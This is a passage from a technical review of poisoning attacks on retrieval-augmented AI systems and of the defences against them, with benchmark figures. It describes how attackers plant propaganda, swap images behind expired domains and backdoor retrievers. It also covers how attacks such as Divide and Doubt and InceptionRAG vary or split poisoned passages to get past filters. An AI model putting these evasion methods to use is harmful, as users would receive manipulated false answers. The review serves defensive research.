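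Alyukov and colleagues blame data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. Few other pages on these topics are available to fill the top-k results, so propaganda written for human readers can reach the model without any optimization. The model may then cite it because the search returned nothing else.

One of GDI's questions was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Russian state media had reported that it had, but according to GDI it had not. When GDI asked Mistral Large eight times, the answers ranged from a plain yes to a statement that there was no evidence. Claude Sonnet 5 attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation.

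Across the study, Claude flagged or contradicted the claim in 60% of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral in 20%. Claude presented it as true in 28% of them, and Mistral in 48%. Answers that presented the claim as true therefore made up about 20% of all Claude's answers on contested or false claims and about 34% of Mistral's, well below the headline figure of about 70%.

A cited page may also have had no effect on the answer. The model could have learned the claim in training or agreed with a leading question. The blog post objects that the Demos study did not separate retrieval from memory. The objection is fair, but Miller reports that the foundation's material appeared through 437 different links, and models are unlikely to have recalled so many from training. Asking the same questions with web search switched off would show how much the models had already learned in training.

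An even better test is to remove the suspect pages and ask again, as *Prevented is Not Protected* did with planted passages. GDI did something similar with Claude, excluding 191 websites from its searches. Those sites had appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers, and after the exclusion they appeared for only one. But the number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly differed (10 and 13 of 34 in the two conditions). GDI rightly calls the sample too small to show a difference, but the result still suggests that a site didn't necessarily cause an answer just because the model read it. Other sites may have carried the same claim, which would fit what Miller calls "synthetic laundering", where one source appears through many websites and looks like several.

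Even if the pages did change the answers, somebody may have written them only to persuade people. Miller's evidence of intent includes an audit in which 98% of the foundation's pages allowed AI crawlers to extract unlimited text. But according to the blog post, the setting in question, which tells search engines they may show a preview of any length, is the default in a common WordPress plugin. The same setting appears on Demos's own announcement and on Nilsson-Julien's article.

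How much the setting reveals depends on how common it is elsewhere. The relevant ratio is

$$\frac{P(\text{setting}\mid\text{page targets AI})}{P(\text{setting}\mid\text{page does not target AI})}$$

If 98% of targeted pages and 90% of ordinary ones (an invented figure) had the setting, the ratio would be 1.09, and finding the setting on a page would be almost no evidence that the page was targeted. If only 10% of ordinary pages had it, the ratio would be 9.8. Demos would need to audit ordinary news sites in the same way to support its conclusion. Miller also points to the foundation's confident style, dense statistics and invented chains of attribution, but propagandists used all of these on human readers long before chatbots existed.

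The people involved provide better evidence of intent. The Cipher Brief's *AI Summaries Are Susceptible to Manipulation* describes leaked documents about a Russian "Project 2026" as evidence that influence campaigns are turning from social media to the sources that AI systems use. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) relays a claim by John Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, that his websites had "infected approximately 35 per cent of all worldwide artificial intelligence". The claim shows what he wants to achieve, but his figure has no known basis and he benefits if people believe it.

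### From a changed answer to a harmed person

Demos and GDI graded answers but did not study the people who might read them. Microsoft describes, as illustrations, a business that fails after putting its reserves into cryptocurrency on a poisoned assistant's advice, and a parent who is never told about a game's unmoderated chat. Germain's hot-dog title was deliberately harmless.

The lack of recorded victims is hard to interpret because the harm would be hard to notice. If poisoning leads an assistant to recommend a poor supplier, the user sees an ordinary recommendation. To trace it to poisoning, the user would have to find the planted memory or web page and show that the assistant would otherwise have recommended another supplier. Few users could do this, and operators have little reason to publish such cases.

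Sales of manipulation services don't provide this evidence. According to The Cipher Brief, sellers on Chinese shopping sites charge about $520 to $4,765 for three months' use of GEO tools. One provider claims to have more than 200 clients and guarantees a place among an AI platform's top three recommendations. Customers evidently hope that this works, but the provider's guarantee is advertising and doesn't show that it does.

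### Routes into caption and image databases

None of these cases involved a music or image generator, so the risk to those systems has to be judged from how people build their databases.

An outsider can publish false captions wherever a collector might find them. But if an operator downloads a finished collection such as MusicCaps once and never updates it, outsiders cannot add anything after that. The contributor in Wen and colleagues' scenario therefore needs an operator who keeps collecting from public sources.

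The Pravda network shows how quickly new material can enter one such source. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the disinformation research group DFRLab, traced the network's English-language pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that developers use to build datasets. The archive held 37 of these pages in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. DFRLab expects training on them to skew future models' answers about Russian foreign policy, though they are a tiny part of an archive of billions of pages. A retrieval database built from the same archive would be more sensitive to them on narrow topics, where there are few other entries to retrieve.

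An entry that relies on a link can change after somebody has approved it. Many large image-text datasets contain captions and web addresses, while the pictures remain on other people's servers. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) describes an attack in which someone buys expired domains and puts new pictures at the old addresses, so that anyone who downloads the dataset later gets different pictures from the ones its compilers saw. The paper found that many popular datasets had weak quality checks on domains, if any, and that anyone could buy enough expired domains to control a modest fraction of a dataset. It found no sign that anyone was exploiting this at the time.

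The paper studied training data. The operator of a retrieval database who had already copied the original pictures would not be affected by later changes, but one who downloaded them after the domain changed hands would index the attacker's picture beside a genuine caption. If the retriever ranked entries by caption, the attacker's picture would appear in the results wherever the original would have.

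The riskiest design would store embeddings of the pictures but load the files only when a request arrives. If an attacker replaced a file after its embedding was stored, the retriever would still rank the entry by $\mathrm{sim}(f_t(q), f_v(I_{\text{old}}))$, but the generator would receive $I_{\text{new}}$. The new picture could show anything, because only the old one would have to satisfy the retrieval condition. This is an inference from the design, not a measured result. Replacing a recording would not affect a music system like the one Wen and colleagues tested, which uses only the captions.

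User uploads would give an attacker the most direct access if a service adds them to a database that it searches when responding to other customers. The JOB attack on image generators requires planting four pictures in the database and sending many requests to find a trigger that works with them. An attacker could do both with an ordinary account on such a service.

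## How can the database and the retriever be protected before use?

A service that indexes its customers' uploads can search only the files of the customer who made the request, so that pictures planted by an attacker with an ordinary account do not affect anyone else's results. Each of the other controls that act before a request arrives also removes one kind of access, so an operator needs several.

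The table matches five controls with the attackers described earlier. These matches are inferred from what each attacker can reach rather than from tests. Signed provenance is a tamper-evident record of who supplied a database entry. A hash is a short value computed from a file, and it changes whenever the file changes.

| Control | Outside contributor | Insider with write access | Database supplier | Retriever supplier |
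|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted write access | Stops direct additions, but not material the operator collects | Limits what one account can change | No effect | No effect |
| Review of new entries | Stops what reviewers recognize | Helps if someone else does the review | Helps only if reviewers check the whole collection | No effect |
| Signed provenance | Keeps out unknown sources | Shows who made a change | Shows who supplied the data | Shows who supplied the model |
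| Fixed, hashed version | Stops later additions | Reveals later changes | Stops later swaps, but not poison in the original | Reveals a swapped model file |
| Retriever vetting | No effect | No effect | Helps if the database comes with a retriever | Stops some compromised models |

The non-profit OWASP publishes a list of common security risks in language-model applications. Its entry *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* warns that flaws in how a system generates, stores or retrieves embeddings can let someone inject harmful content, manipulate outputs or read sensitive information. The category was new in the 2025 edition, and Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* reports that the 2026 edition kept it. It combines poisoning, which depends on who can write to the database, with leaks, which depend on who can read from it, so the two problems need different controls.

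### Permission to write and permission to read

It can be hard to tell who has write access to the database. In August 2024 Slack fixed a flaw in its AI assistant, which searched messages in public channels, including channels the user had never joined. According to Schneider, an attacker with an account in the same workspace could post instructions in a public channel. If the assistant later retrieved them, it could produce a link that leaked data from the user's conversation. Slack reported no evidence of unauthorized access to customer data. Restricting who could edit the index would not have prevented this, because anyone who could post a message could add an entry.

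Most published access control systems restrict who can read documents. *Integrating Access Control with Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chen, Tackman and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that the survey by Xu and colleagues calls AC-RAG. A second database records which users may see each document. After a search, the system removes documents that the user may not see and passes the rest to the language model.

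The test used 40 patient profiles written by GPT-4. One kind of user could see all of them and another only three. When a restricted user asked about two patients, the system described one and said it had no access to the other. The paper reports that the answers followed the permissions but doesn't say how many questions the team tried. The team did not test poisoning, and a doctor with permission to read a falsified profile would still receive it. Read permissions can limit how many people a poisoned entry reaches, but they don't keep it out of the database.

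Encryption protects confidential text from readers without permission, but it too leaves the ranking of poisoned entries unchanged. *SecureRAG* searches encrypted data and lets only users with the right attributes decrypt the results, which reportedly adds 0.05 seconds. Schneider also recommends encrypting stored embeddings, because an attacker who steals them can recover 50–70% of the original words.

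### Reviewing entries before they go in

Schneider advises treating new documents with as much suspicion as user input. An operator would verify where each document came from, scan it for hidden instructions, and record every later change in a log that nobody can edit. Scanning can stop an indirect prompt injection, but it would miss a poisoned music caption, which contains only a description and no hidden instructions.

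Human reviewers can judge content as well as form. *D-RAG* (Andersen, Avalos and colleagues, 2025) proposes dividing a database into subject communities in which experts vote on every new entry. The proposer supplies sources, the other members check the entry against them, and the system adds it if at least 70% approve. The system also records hashes of the entry and its sources on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter.

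The votes are secret. Member i votes $v_i=1$ to accept or $v_i=0$ to reject, picks a random number $r_i$, and publishes the vote in encrypted form. Multiplying the encrypted votes adds up the votes inside them:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{m} g^{v_i}A^{r_i}=g^{\sum_i v_i}\,A^{\sum_i r_i}\pmod p$$

Here g and p are fixed public numbers, and A is a public key that the members create together. The members decrypt jointly to remove the factor containing A and learn the total without seeing any individual vote.

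In a community of 20, an entry needs 14 approvals. Attackers would have to control 14 members to push a false entry through on their own, but seven could block any entry, including a correction of an earlier mistake. The system also hides who proposed an entry to prevent bias, so the community can't tell which member to expel if a false entry gets through.

Andersen and colleagues measured how quickly the system runs and how well GPT-4o ranks documents by relevance, but they did not test whether experts would reject poisoned entries. With up to 100 simulated members, the cryptographic steps for proposing and voting took less than 0.6 seconds. This excludes the time an expert needs to read the entry and check its sources, which would take longest in practice. The ranking test used six queries about aerodynamics and measured only relevance, and a poisoned entry can be as relevant as a sound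 one. With ten documents per query, the best prompt put a relevant document first every time, and the others did so 83% of the time.

### What a signature proves

A supplier signs an entry by combining the entry's hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the secret key signed the entry and that nobody has changed it since. The signature proves who supplied the entry, but not that the entry is true or harmless, so a false caption can have a valid signature.

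Signatures still let the operator refuse entries from unknown suppliers and, after finding one poisoned entry, review everything else from the same supplier. An attacker can get around these checks by stealing a trusted supplier's key or, if anyone can register a key, by registering many.

For captioned media, the signature should cover the caption and the media file together. One way is to sign the combined hash

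$$h=H\big(\text{caption}\,\Vert\,H(\text{media file})\,\Vert\,\text{source}\,\Vert\,\text{date}\big)$$

where H is the hash function and the double bars join the items. If the signature covered only the caption, an attacker could replace the picture or recording without invalidating it. With the combined hash, an operator who downloads a picture from an expired domain can see that it isn't the one the supplier signed.

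A fixed, hashed version of a dataset gives similar protection without signatures. The operator downloads the collection once, records its hash, and builds the index from that copy. Outsiders then cannot add anything, but any poisoned data already in the collection remains, and the operator gives up automatic updates. A sensible compromise is to compare each new version with the old one and review only the differences.

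An operator can compute the embeddings from the original files with a trusted encoder. Hashing the stored embeddings is not enough, because they may never have matched the files. Recomputing them isn't possible if the supplier publishes only embeddings, as the BadRDM attacker can do.

Besides D-RAG, Xu and colleagues list only one provenance system, Proof-Carrying Answers, which extends the cryptographic record from the stored evidence to the finished answer.

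*A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) goes beyond checking identity and scores each source's reliability by the quality of the answers it leads to. The scores become useful only as users ask questions, so they offer little protection at first. The blockchain makes the scores hard to falsify, but they can still be wrong. A patient attacker could earn a high score with good material and then add a poisoned entry.

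### Vetting a downloaded retriever

Operators can reduce the risk of a compromised retriever by downloading the model from its original publisher and checking the file against the published hash. This stops a stranger from passing off an altered copy as the original. It doesn't help if the publisher is malicious, or if the operator chooses a stranger's "improved" version, for which no trusted hash exists.

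Ordinary requests won't expose a backdoor in such a version, and random tests are very unlikely to find a trigger that the attacker chose at random. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{20}$ five-word phrases, so a million random tests would have about a one in a hundred trillion chance of finding a five-word trigger. Testing common phrases could still reveal a backdoor that ordinary users are likely to set off.

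Comparing a downloaded retriever with the official model can reveal changes but not prove tampering, because legitimate fine-tuning also changes the file. The official model is safer, and a modified one is worth using only if its improvement justifies the risk, especially since retraining on clean data removed little of BadRDM's backdoor. Vetting the retriever does not protect against JOB, which works with an unmodified retriever.

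### Does the caption match its own recording?

In a music system that searches only captions, the attacker can attach a poisoned caption to any recording. An operator could therefore check each caption against its own audio before adding the entry. For a caption c with recording a, the check computes

$$s=\cos\big(f_t(c),\,f_A(a)\big)$$

where $f_t$ and $f_A$ are the text and audio encoders of a model such as CLAP. If s is below a threshold, the system holds the entry back for a person to review. The operator could set the threshold using trusted pairs. If it rejected the lowest-scoring 5% of them, a collection the size of MusicCaps would produce about 276 false alarms, few enough for a person to listen to.

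Suppose an attacker plants a caption that ostensibly describes calm study music but also mentions detuned drones and hollow reverberation. The scores below are invented, and the threshold is 0.15.

| Recording attached to the caption | Similarity | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic noise | 0.04 | Held back |
| An ordinary calm piano piece | 0.24 | Accepted |
| Music generated from the caption itself | 0.42 | Accepted |

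The check could catch the traffic noise because the caption and the recording have almost nothing in common. It could miss the piano piece because CLAP is bad at detecting when a few details are wrong, as Cheng and Lerch's experiments with swapped instrument properties suggest.

The generated recording is the hardest case. An attacker can put the poisoned caption into a public music generator and submit the result, which may match the caption better than many genuine recordings match theirs. The caption then describes its recording accurately, so a more accurate model would accept it with more confidence. The only false part is the claim that the music suits studying, which can't be checked from the audio.

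This is an inference for music, because nobody appears to have tested the check against poisoned music captions. Ha and colleagues' study of images supports it, since all of the planted pairs passed a similar check. The check would therefore require an attacker to produce a matching recording as well as write a caption, but producing one is now easy. The operator would have to obtain audio that a caption-only system doesn't otherwise need.

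### Tracing a bad answer to its source

Some poisoned entries will get past these controls, and the operator then has to find them. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGForensics, a method for doing this in text systems. When a user reports a wrong answer, the system repeats the search for the user's question and uses a language model to check whether each of the top-k passages encourages that answer. It removes the passages that do and searches again, until it has found k passages that don't.

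If all five retrieved passages are poisoned, for example, the first round should remove them. The second round retrieves the next five, and the process stops if these are clean. The language model has then judged ten passages, even if the database holds millions.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on NQ, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, using 50 wrong answers for each combination of dataset and attack. The attacks were the two versions of PoisonedRAG and a third attack that planted instructions. They used GPT-4o-mini to judge the passages.

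| Measure | RAGForensics, range over nine tests |
|---|---|
| Passages classified correctly | 97.4–99.6% |
| Clean passages wrongly flagged | 0.4–2.7% |
| Poisoned passages missed | 0–3.2% |

A simpler approach, asking the answering model which passages it had used, classified 83.4% to 100% of passages correctly. It did as well as RAGForensics on planted instructions but worse on false passages. Zhang and colleagues also tested RAGForensics against attackers who knew about it. Some added a sentence claiming that the passage would lead to the correct answer, and others inserted the correct answer itself. RAGForensics still classified at least 96.4% of passages correctly.

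However, the method relies on the user's report being right. The language model is told to ignore whether a passage is true, so it flags any passage that supports the reported answer, including honest mistakes. If an attacker reported a correct answer as wrong, the system would remove the passages that support it, so an operator has to confirm that the answer is wrong before removing anything.

A wrong answer can also come from the model's training. If the answer stays the same after the flagged passages are removed, Zhang and colleagues conclude that no attack caused it, and they add a correct passage designed to rank high for that question. They also acknowledge that RAGForensics can't trace attacks that aim only to make answers wrong in random ways, because the answer then contains too little information about which passage caused it. *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025) presents a later method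 that scores each passage's responsibility using signals from both retrieval and the response.

### Tracing influence through the model

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, look for poison before the model answers. Their method, TRACE, measures how strongly each token in a retrieved passage affects the model's tendency to begin an answer:

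$$\text{Influence}(x_i)=\big\lVert\nabla_{x_i}\log P_\theta(y\mid x_{1:n})\big\rVert_2$$

Here $x_i$ is the embedding of token i, y is a fixed phrase that introduces an answer, and $P_\theta$ is the probability the model gives that phrase. A large value means that a small change to the token would change the probability a lot.

TRACE collects the most influential words from each passage and keeps those that recur across several passages. It then replaces y with each of these words in turn and repeats the measurement. If influential words recur across passages again, it flags the retrieved set as poisoned. The recurring words often include the attacker's false answer, which the operator can use to find the poisoned passages.

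The test used six small open models with five poisoned passages per question. In its most sensitive setting, TRACE detected more than 90% of attacks on nearly all the models. It revealed part of the attacker's answer about 90% of the time on NQ and MS-MARCO, and more than 70% of the time on HotpotQA. In a comparison on three of the models, TRACE detected 95.3% to 100% of attacks in 1 to 9 seconds per question, while RAGForensics detected 84.7% to 99.0% in 5 to 17 seconds. The comparison doesn't include false alarms.

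False alarms are a serious problem for TRACE. In a balanced setting, it detected 88.1% of attacks and wrongly flagged 13.2% of clean sets. At these rates, if 10 of 10,000 requests retrieved poison, it would catch about nine and raise about 1,300 false alarms. False alarms are more common when genuine passages agree with each other. Chen and colleagues found a false alarm rate of 39.2% on 17 questions for which at least three genuine passages supported the right answer.

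TRACE also needs access to the model's gradients, which commercial services rarely provide. It looks for words that recur across passages, so it would probably miss an attack such as AuthChain, which uses a single poisoned entry.

### Could either method trace a picture or a piece of music?

Neither study tested this. RAGForensics should adapt most easily to systems that answer questions about images, since the output is still text. A vision-language model could check whether a retrieved picture supports the reported answer, such as that Rembrandt is holding a sword. In the design that Vis-Poison attacked, only one image reaches the generator, so a log of retrieved images would be enough to identify it.

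Generated music contains no wrong answer that the operator could match to a retrieved caption. A user might report only that a study track felt unsettling. The operator could turn the complaint into a description, such as low, detuned drones, and ask a language model which retrieved captions would lead to that sound. This might work for captions like those in Wen and colleagues' attack, although a vague complaint would give the model little information. The operator would also need a record of the captions retrieved for each request, because a rewritten prompt doesn't show where its words came from.

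A more direct test is to remove a group of captions A and generate the music again:

$$\Delta_A=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Big[s\big(G(q,C,z_j)\big)-s\big(G(q,C\setminus A,z_j)\big)\Big]$$

G is the generator, q is the request, C is the set of retrieved captions, and $z_j$ is the random starting point, which must be the same in both versions. The score s measures how strongly the music shows the fault. A large $\Delta_A$ means the removed captions helped cause the fault. Removing one caption at a time might show no effect, because four similar poisoned captions would remain. Testing every combination of five captions with four starting points would require generating 128 pieces of music, which is practical for one serious complaint but not for routine checks.

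TRACE's measure of influence could in principle work on an open music generator, but its search for recurring words probably wouldn't, because genuine captions also repeat words. Captions for calm music repeat "slow" and "piano", for example, much as legitimate passages repeat a correct answer.

Tracing entries could lead an operator to delete harmless ones if the retriever itself has a backdoor. BadRDM's trigger also retrieves genuine pictures of the target, so a system that removed each retrieved picture and searched again would keep deleting genuine pictures. Before deleting anything, the operator should run the same request through a trusted retriever and check whether it returns the same entries.

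## Can poisoned entries be filtered out or outvoted after retrieval?

A defence can act between retrieval and generation, before a bad answer reaches the user, whereas tracing begins only afterwards. The system can remove retrieved entries that look planted, keep those that agree with one another, or answer from each entry separately and combine the answers. Researchers built these methods mainly for systems that answer questions in text. Most of the methods need poisoned entries to be a minority of the top-k, but in the music experiment poisoned entries were usually the majority.

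### Removing entries that look planted

*TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) filters retrieved passages with up to three checks. A clustering check embeds the passages again with a second encoder, sorts them into three groups and keeps the largest. An overlap check drops any passage whose first 20 tokens repeat most of the question. A consistency check has a language model answer the question without the passages, then drops those that firmly contradict its answer, unless they give evidence that the facts have changed.

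The overlap check targets entries that copy the question, as PoisonedRAG's black-box entries do. A ten-word question contains nine pairs of neighbouring words. A passage that opens with a copy of the question repeats all nine, so its overlap is 1, which exceeds the threshold of 0.8. A passage that opens with a paraphrase might repeat three, an overlap of 0.33, and would pass the check.

In the main test, the attacker planted five passages per question and the system retrieved 50. The clustering and overlap checks together reduced the success of PoisonedRAG's black-box attack from 67% to 3% on NQ, from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA and from 64% to 4% on MS-MARCO. Accuracy under attack recovered to within 2 to 16 percentage points of its level without an attack. The overlap check provided most of the protection. It reduced success on NQ to 4% by itself, while clustering alone reduced it to 33%.

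When the attacker paraphrased the question, nearly all the planted passages still reached the top 50, and the attack succeeded 32% of the time on NQ against the same two checks. Adding the consistency check lowered this to 15% but added 16 to 19 seconds per question. That check also keeps every passage when the language model can't answer the question on its own, which is when retrieval is most needed.

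TRIS failed when the system retrieved only five passages, and the attack succeeded 85% to 93% of the time. Bin Munir and colleagues blame the difficulty of sorting so few passages into groups. Another cause may be that five planted passages can fill all five places, and TRIS returns the passages unfiltered if its checks would remove them all. The music system also retrieved five captions by default.

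### Keeping the entries that agree

Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RAGSentinel*, look for a consistent majority among the passages instead of signs of planting. They run the question through an encoder, first alone and then followed by each passage, and record how far each passage shifts the encoder's internal state. The method ignores dimensions that hardly react and shortens unusually large shifts. This gives a shift $\bar\delta_i$ for passage i. It then subtracts the average shift, which mostly reflects the shared topic, and finds the centre of what remains:

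$$z_i=\bar\delta_i-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\bar\delta_j,\qquad c=\arg\min_x\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lVert x-z_i\rVert$$

The centre c is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the $z_i$. In one dimension it is the ordinary median. The mean of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 is 22, but the median is 3, so one extreme value barely affects the median. If three of the five values were extreme, the median would be extreme too. RAGSentinel scores each passage by how much its direction differs from the directions of c and the passage's nearest neighbours, and sends at most half of the passages (rounded up) to the language model.

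Quan and colleagues prove that the selected passages contain no poison under certain conditions. Poisoned passages must make up less than half of the top-k, the genuine ones must produce similar shifts, and each poisoned one must lie far enough from every genuine one. An operator can't verify the last two conditions for a live request without already knowing which passages are poisoned. The proof also bounds how far $k'$ poisoned passages can drag the centre, using the factor

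$$\frac{k}{k-2k'}$$

With ten passages, this factor is 1.25 if one is poisoned and 5 if four are. If five are poisoned, the denominator is zero, so there is no bound.

The experiments show a similar decline. With one poisoned passage among ten, no attack in the main comparison succeeded more than 11% of the time, and with two, the success rate stayed below 14%. With four or more, the system gave the attacker's answer more often than the correct one.

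### Answering from each entry separately

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, which has the language model answer from each passage separately, so a poisoned passage can corrupt only the answer drawn from it. For multiple-choice questions, the system takes a majority vote of these answers.

Planting $k'$ passages pushes at most $k'$ genuine ones out of the top-k, and the remaining $k-k'$ vote as before. The attacker cannot change the result if

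$$\text{votes for the winner}-\text{votes for the runner-up}>k'$$

among those remaining passages. For example, an attacker who plants one passage among ten leaves nine genuine votes. If six favour one answer and three another, the lead is three and the attacker's single vote can't overturn it. If the genuine votes split five to four, the attacker can force a tie. Against five poisoned passages, even five unanimous genuine ones have a lead of only five, which is not enough.

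This reasoning makes it possible to certify an answer. For a question with correct answer a, the certified score τ is the worst result that any attacker within the limit can cause:

$$\tau=\min_{\text{any }k'\text{ planted passages}} M(\text{answer},a)$$

M scores the answer, and on question-answering tasks it is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The guarantee covers any content the attacker might write, even if the attacker knows the whole defence, as long as no more than $k'$ retrieved passages are poisoned. A certified accuracy of 69% means that, for 69% of the test questions, no attacker within that limit could make the answer wrong. The calculation uses clean passages and the correct answer, so it measures robustness on a test set, and an operator can't use it to check whether a particular live answer is safe.

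Free text needs another way to combine answers, since "Everest" and "the highest is Mount Everest" should count as the same vote. One version of RobustRAG counts keywords, at most once per answer, and asks the language model to write a final answer from the common ones. With the default settings for short answers, a keyword needs a count of at least

$$\mu=\min(0.2\,n,\;3)$$

where n is the number of passages that produced an answer instead of "I don't know". If all ten do, a keyword needs two appearances, so one poisoned passage can't introduce a new word by itself. If only four do, the threshold falls to 0.8 and a single appearance is enough. The method therefore protects poorly when few of the retrieved passages address the question.

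A second version works one token at a time. The model computes next-token probabilities from each passage separately, and the method adds them up and picks the token with the highest total. If that token's lead over the runner-up is too small, the method uses the token the model would choose without any retrieved text.

The table gives results for Llama 2 with ten retrieved passages, using majority voting for multiple choice and the keyword version for the other tasks.

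| Task | Ordinary system, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, certified against one poisoned passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 79.0% | 78.0% | 69.0% |
| Short answers, RealtimeQA | 61.0% | 64.0% | 34.0% |
| Short answers, NQ | 57.0% | 56.0% | 31.0% |
| Biographies, scored out of 100 | 71.8 | 62.2 | 46.4 |

Certified accuracy falls by about half when answers are free text. When Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG against actual attacks with one poisoned passage, it did better than its guarantee, and at most 15% of the attacks succeeded. Separate answering took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary generation.

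### Which defences held in the 2025 benchmark

Zhang and colleagues' *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* tested 13 attacks and seven defences in the same setup. It used five question collections, two expanded versions of each, and 100 target questions for each category of attack. By default, GPT-4o-mini answered from the top five retrieved passages.

Seven of the attacks promoted a chosen false answer, three tried to make the system refuse to answer chosen questions, and three caused refusals when a trigger appeared. One of the last three, Phantom, never got its passages retrieved on NQ, so its results there roughly show how each defence affects accuracy when no poison is present.

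| Defence, on NQ | Success of attacks promoting false answers | Success of attacks causing refusals | Accuracy when no poison was retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51–97% | 59–87% | 99% |
| Paraphrasing the question | 60–96% | 55–97% | 69% |
| Perplexity filter | 50–98% | 63–88% | 96% |
| Embedding-length filter | 50–97% | 63–87% | 96% |
| InstructRAG | 36–62% | 0–7% | 98% |
| AstuteRAG | 33–69% | 0–8% | 95% |
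| RobustRAG | 23–31% | 11–53% | 84% |
| TrustRAG | 3–6% | 0–1% | 82% |

A perplexity filter removes text to which a language model assigns low probability, so it is unlikely to catch a fluent false passage. The embedding-length filter did no better because the system ranked passages by cosine similarity, which ignores length, so an attacker gained nothing by making embeddings unusually long. InstructRAG has the model explain which passages help answer the question, and AstuteRAG reconciles the passages with information the model learned in training. Both methods prevented most refusals but not false answers.

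TrustRAG was the only defence that withstood all of these attacks. It removes tight clusters of similar passages and then has a language model assess the evidence. But it answered only 68% to 72% of the questions correctly when attacked with false answers, compared with 82% for the undefended system without an attack.

Quan and colleagues directly measured accuracy on clean data and also tested attacks that got one poisoned passage into the top ten. The table shows their results averaged over three language models and three question collections.

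| Defence | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under PoisonedRAG | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 50% | 43% |
| InstructRAG | 78% | 57% | 38% |
| AstuteRAG | 75% | 69% | 16% |
| TrustRAG | 74% | 73% | 16% |
| RAGSentinel | 70% | 67% | 6% |
| RobustRAG | 67% | 68% | 16% |

TrustRAG did worse here than in the benchmark, perhaps because a single poisoned passage doesn't form a cluster. RAGSentinel stopped the most attacks but lowered accuracy on clean data by six points, probably because it discards half the passages whether or not any are poisoned.

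Whether that price is worth paying depends on how often attacks happen. If a fraction f of requests retrieves poison, overall accuracy is

$$(1-f)\,A_{\text{clean}}+f\,A_{\text{attacked}}$$

On these averages, RAGSentinel gives more correct answers than an undefended system only if f exceeds about 26%, and TrustRAG only if f exceeds about 6%. These thresholds apply if every wrong answer is equally bad. An operator who fears a particular false answer, such as a dangerous medical dose, could reasonably use either defense at much lower attack rates, even though it would give fewer correct answers overall.

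### Attacks designed to get past the defences

*Divide and Doubt* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, September 2026) notes that PoisonedRAG's five passages resemble one another, which makes them easy to find by clustering. Its attack writes four passages that support the same false answer in different styles and with different supporting material. It rewrites any passage that shares too much wording with another. A fifth passage casts doubt on the evidence for the correct answer without stating that answer, then reports that a later check supports the false one.

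The table shows success on HotpotQA for attackers without access to the retriever, averaged over three language models. The attacker planted five passages and the system retrieved five. An attack counted as successful only if the response contained the false answer and omitted the correct one.

| Defence | PoisonedRAG | Divide and Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 91% |
| TrustRAG | 2% | 29% |
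| SeCon-RAG | 2% | 26% |
| RAGuard | 6% | 64% |
| AstuteRAG | 48% | 63% |
| RobustRAG | 68% | 70% |
| InstructRAG | 79% | 81% |
| RAGDefender | 92% | 91% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 93% | 92% |

The new attack made the most difference against TrustRAG and SeCon-RAG, which use clustering, and RAGuard, which looks for improbable text and unusually close matches to the question. Varied wording seems to be the main reason. In a separate test with one model, Chen and colleagues removed their limits on shared wording. The attack's average success against TrustRAG and SeCon-RAG fell from 43.6% to 26.5%, and the share of poisoned passages that survived the clustering filter fell from 90.5% to 42.9%.

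RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG come with proofs of robustness, but the proofs assume a limit on the number of poisoned passages. This test exceeded that limit, and PoisonedRAG defeated both defenses in most cases. RobustRAG let through 68% of PoisonedRAG attacks here, where all five passages could be poisoned, compared with an average of 16% in Quan and colleagues' tests, where one passage in ten was poisoned.

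Chen and colleagues didn't test TRIS or RAGSentinel. The attack gives each passage a different version of the question, so TRIS's overlap check might miss it, as it missed paraphrases. RAGSentinel's guarantee wouldn't apply, since poisoned passages could outnumber genuine ones.

*InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) splits a false claim across passages so that no single passage contains all of it. To make a model name the wrong winner of the 2018 World Cup, one passage says that Argentina won some other event, and another says that the same team won both that event and the World Cup. A model that reads both can conclude that Argentina won the World Cup. The attack also adds short endings that make the passages seem more authoritative, and it optimizes these endings by querying the target system.

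This attack succeeded 72.3% of the time on NQ against a filter that looks for unusual attention patterns, while earlier attacks reached at most 16.7%. It remained effective when genuine passages outnumbered planted ones four to one, and larger language models were more vulnerable. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, by contrast, few split-knowledge attacks succeeded on a small model and none on a larger one. The optimized endings and the passage that explicitly links the two events may explain the difference.

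Answering from each passage separately should block this attack, because neither passage gives the false answer alone. *InceptionRAG* proposes a defence, HODOR, based on the same idea. Separate answering would not help against Divide and Doubt, in which every passage supports the false answer by itself.

### Counting the votes in the music experiment

With five captions retrieved per request, an average of 4.5 were poisoned, leaving only 23 clean captions across all 50 requests. Clean captions need three of the five places to win a vote, so 23 could win at most seven requests. A majority vote would therefore have favored the attacker on at least 43 of the 50.

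When the retriever returned ten captions, an average of 4.7 were poisoned. A poisoned majority was impossible because the attacker had planted only five captions per request. But the retriever missed just 14 of the 250 planted captions, so at least 36 of the 50 requests retrieved all five and produced a tie between poisoned and clean captions.

Even a tie favours the attacker, because the five poisoned captions describe one kind of sound and the five clean ones describe several. If p poisoned entries vote together and a share a of the genuine ones agree on something else, the genuine side wins only when

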